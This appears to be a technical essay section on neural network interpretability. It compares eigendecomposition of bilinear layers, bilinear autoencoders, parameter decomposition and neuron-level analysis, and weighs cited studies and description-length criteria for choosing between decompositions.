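In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues predict that text will encourage such mixtures because its inputs are sparse, with most words and contexts absent from any one input. To see why, suppose f and g are the input's projections onto two perpendicular features that should both raise the output but never occur together. The layer could compute f² + g² with two neurons or (f + g)² with one. These are equal on real inputs because 2fg is always zero. By the weight-decay formula in the previous section,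 the penalty is 6 for the two neurons and 3 · 2^(2/3), or about 4.8, for the single one. Weight decay therefore favours the mixture, which gives the interaction matrix rank one instead of two.

Here the polysemantic eigenvector is the component the network uses. Splitting it into f and g would make it easier to interpret but would misdescribe the weights, because they also produce a response to f and g together that neither feature would produce alone. The components a network uses can therefore differ from the ones a person can understand.

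Pearce and colleagues say that eigendecomposition alone won't be enough to extract features with single meanings. They present it as a starting point for other methods, including SAEs, and say they use the word "feature" loosely, for directions that look interpretable.

### Choices that change the answer

The eigenvectors also depend heavily on the choice of output direction. In the 60-degree example, the two outputs use the same two features in different proportions, and their top eigenvectors are 15 degrees apart. Decomposing each output separately would give four directions where the network has two. The eigenvectors also changed in the larger-scale "swim" example, where subtracting other verbs replaced eigenvectors about grammar with eigenvectors about water.

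The eigenvectors also depend on how we measure length in the input space, because that determines which directions count as perpendicular. If we describe each input by p = a·x and q = b·x, the output is p² + q² and the features lie along perpendicular axes. But both eigenvalues are then 1, so every direction is an eigenvector and we still can't single out a and b. We could for the second output, p² + 2q², because its eigenvalues differ. No choice of coordinates is obviously right. An image classifier's embedding space, its pixel space and a space rescaled by typical activations all give different eigenvectors for the same function.

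An invertible change of coordinates preserves both the number of positive eigenvalues and the number of negative ones, by Sylvester's law of inertia. It also preserves the set of projections that affect the output. If an output depends on two features in a 512-dimensional space, the decomposition finds the plane they span, even when neither eigenvector matches the direction of a feature. Claims about a subspace are therefore safer than claims about a single eigenvector.

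### Bilinear autoencoders

One response is to stop representing each feature as a single direction. An SAE reconstructs an activation vector x, while a bilinear autoencoder reconstructs xxᵀ, the matrix of all products of pairs of x's entries, as a weighted sum of matrices. Each feature has one matrix W. The feature's activation is xᵀWx, and it adds W, scaled by that activation, to the reconstruction. Because xxᵀ is very large, *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) rearranges the loss so that training never builds it. The paper also introduces a version of the loss that orders features by importance, as SVD does, without making them perpendicular.

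They then projected activations onto the subspaces the autoencoder found. The first digits of years formed a circle that wasn't centred on zero, and different senses of "new" formed an off-centre triangle. Two other subspaces, for negated verbs and for conjunctions that introduce subordinate clauses, looked more like ordinary linear features. Projecting onto a single eigenvector would keep only one coordinate of the circle.

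In the later study of a Qwen 3.5 model by Dooms and colleagues, features that each combined a few squares from a shared pool of directions gave better reconstructions than single squared projections. Features that could be any quadratic function the hidden layer can express did better still at every layer they tested. Even features that combine several directions therefore miss some of the structure, though greater flexibility alone would probably also lower the error.

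The shared pool addresses the 60-degree problem because it can contain a and b themselves, and different features can combine them in different proportions. Those proportions supply the information that a single matrix lacks. In the plots by Dooms and colleagues, several non-perpendicular directions often share a feature.

They also present a theorem that quadratic features respond to exponentially fewer inputs than SAE features as the dimension grows. For random inputs of length 1 in 1,024 dimensions, they put the ratio at about 10⁻⁵⁶. The comparison is unfair because it applies the same threshold to a squared projection and an ordinary one. At a threshold of 0.5, the SAE feature needs a projection above 0.5, while the quadratic feature needs one above 0.71 in magnitude. If both needed a projection of the same magnitude, the quadratic feature would respond to twice as many inputs, since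 it accepts either sign.

Bilinear autoencoders also don't show what the network uses. They describe activations, and Dooms and colleagues leave it to future work to test causation by deleting a feature and observing the effect. Because their autoencoders matched each other far more closely in subspaces than in individual features, they suggest asking which decomposition is interpretable instead of which is true.

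### Splitting the weights into sparsely used pieces

Parameter decomposition, the approach behind the earlier work on a 67-million-parameter language model, looks for the parts the network itself uses. It splits the weights into pieces, aiming for each input to need only a few. In stochastic parameter decomposition, a 2025 predecessor to that work, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey weaken the unimportant pieces by random amounts during training and penalise any change in the output.

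To see how this differs from SVD, take a linear layer that turns a into (1, 0) and b into (0, 1), where a and b are the features 60 degrees apart. The SVD again gives terms along the sum and the difference. When only a is present, these terms produce (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), so the layer seems to need two components to handle one feature. If the layer is instead split into one piece for each feature, the same input needs only one piece. The objective of using few pieces therefore favours the split by feature, provided that the training data contains the features separately.

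The method needs data to identify a and b as separate features, so it gives up the main advantage of a weights-only analysis, which is that it needs no data. If the two features always occurred together, the method would have no basis for splitting them.

### The case for single neurons

Perhaps no new set of directions is needed. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron isn't a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the evidence.

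Cammarata attributes the messy later layers of Inception v1, the source of the famous cat-and-car neuron, to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools. With ordinary architectural improvements and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Smaller versions didn't mix unrelated concepts, but had coarser ones, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car. In the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits suggest that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two.)

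On this view, many apparent mixtures result from gradual growth. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested a Qwen model that sends each token to a few specialised MLPs, or experts. Deleting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each step raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of neurons, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

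*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons write to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. In about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This figure covers only concepts contributed simultaneously, and a neuron can still produce the same output for unrelated inputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Whether that neuron has one meaning depends on whether we describe its inputs or its output.

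Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that steering a model through its neurons works about as well as trained methods, but that neurons are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

The most specific criticism so far is about scale. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the loss within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, rising from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, an explanation built from 286,000 of them is impossible to read. The study didn't test the claim that 90% of poles have one job.

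None of this evidence comes from bilinear layers, and it may not carry over to them, because neurons partly lose their special status without the nonlinear function. But a bilinear layer's neurons avoid two of the problems above, since their input directions needn't be perpendicular and all outputs share the same neurons.

The standards also differ, because Cammarata's count allows a neuron one function for each sign. If we split eigenvectors the same way, by the sign of the projection before squaring, the digit-1 eigenvector with two slants would count as two clean units. Nobody seems to have run a fair test, which would describe the neurons and the eigenvectors of one bilinear layer, split both by sign, and compare how well the descriptions predict their activations.

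### Does a shorter description favour eigenvectors?

When several decompositions are exact or nearly exact, Gauderis and colleagues propose choosing the shortest one that is faithful enough. They divide the length of an explanation into two parts. The first describes the components and how they connect, and the second relates the components to human concepts. A new decomposition is better only if it shortens the first part by at least as much as it lengthens the second.

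The length of a description is easier to measure than how hard it is to interpret, so Gauderis and colleagues recommend reducing the length. They justify this with a conjecture that people can understand most of a capable system's important behaviour, because the regularities a network exploits are often ones that people use too. They also prove that compression always helps if the measure of length never ranks a harder-to-interpret decomposition as shorter. That guarantee is close to circular, because designing such a measure requires already knowing what is easy to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that a concise description isn't necessarily easy to understand.

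For a single output, compression does favour eigenvectors, because no other sum of k squared projections approximates the interaction matrix with a smaller squared error. Even in the 60-degree example, when only a is present, the top eigenvector's term supplies 90% of the output, while the term for a supplies 80%. The top eigenvector's term also supplies 90% when only b is present. It doesn't distinguish a from b, but computing this output doesn't require that distinction.

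For a whole layer whose outputs share features, however, separate eigenvectors are the longer description. Suppose 512 outputs each depend on ten features from a common pool of 1,000, in a 512-dimensional space. Listing ten eigenvectors for every output takes about 2.6 million numbers. Listing the pool once, along with each output's ten choices and strengths, takes about 520,000. The eigenvector list is five times as long because it repeats the same features for every output that uses them. Depth makes this worse, as in the tree with 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit. Gauderis and colleagues warn that nobody can follow an exponentially large diagram, even if each part is simple.

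Compression can also select the less readable option. For the two features that never occur together, the polysemantic form (f + g)² gives the same outputs as f² + g² on all real data and takes half as many numbers.
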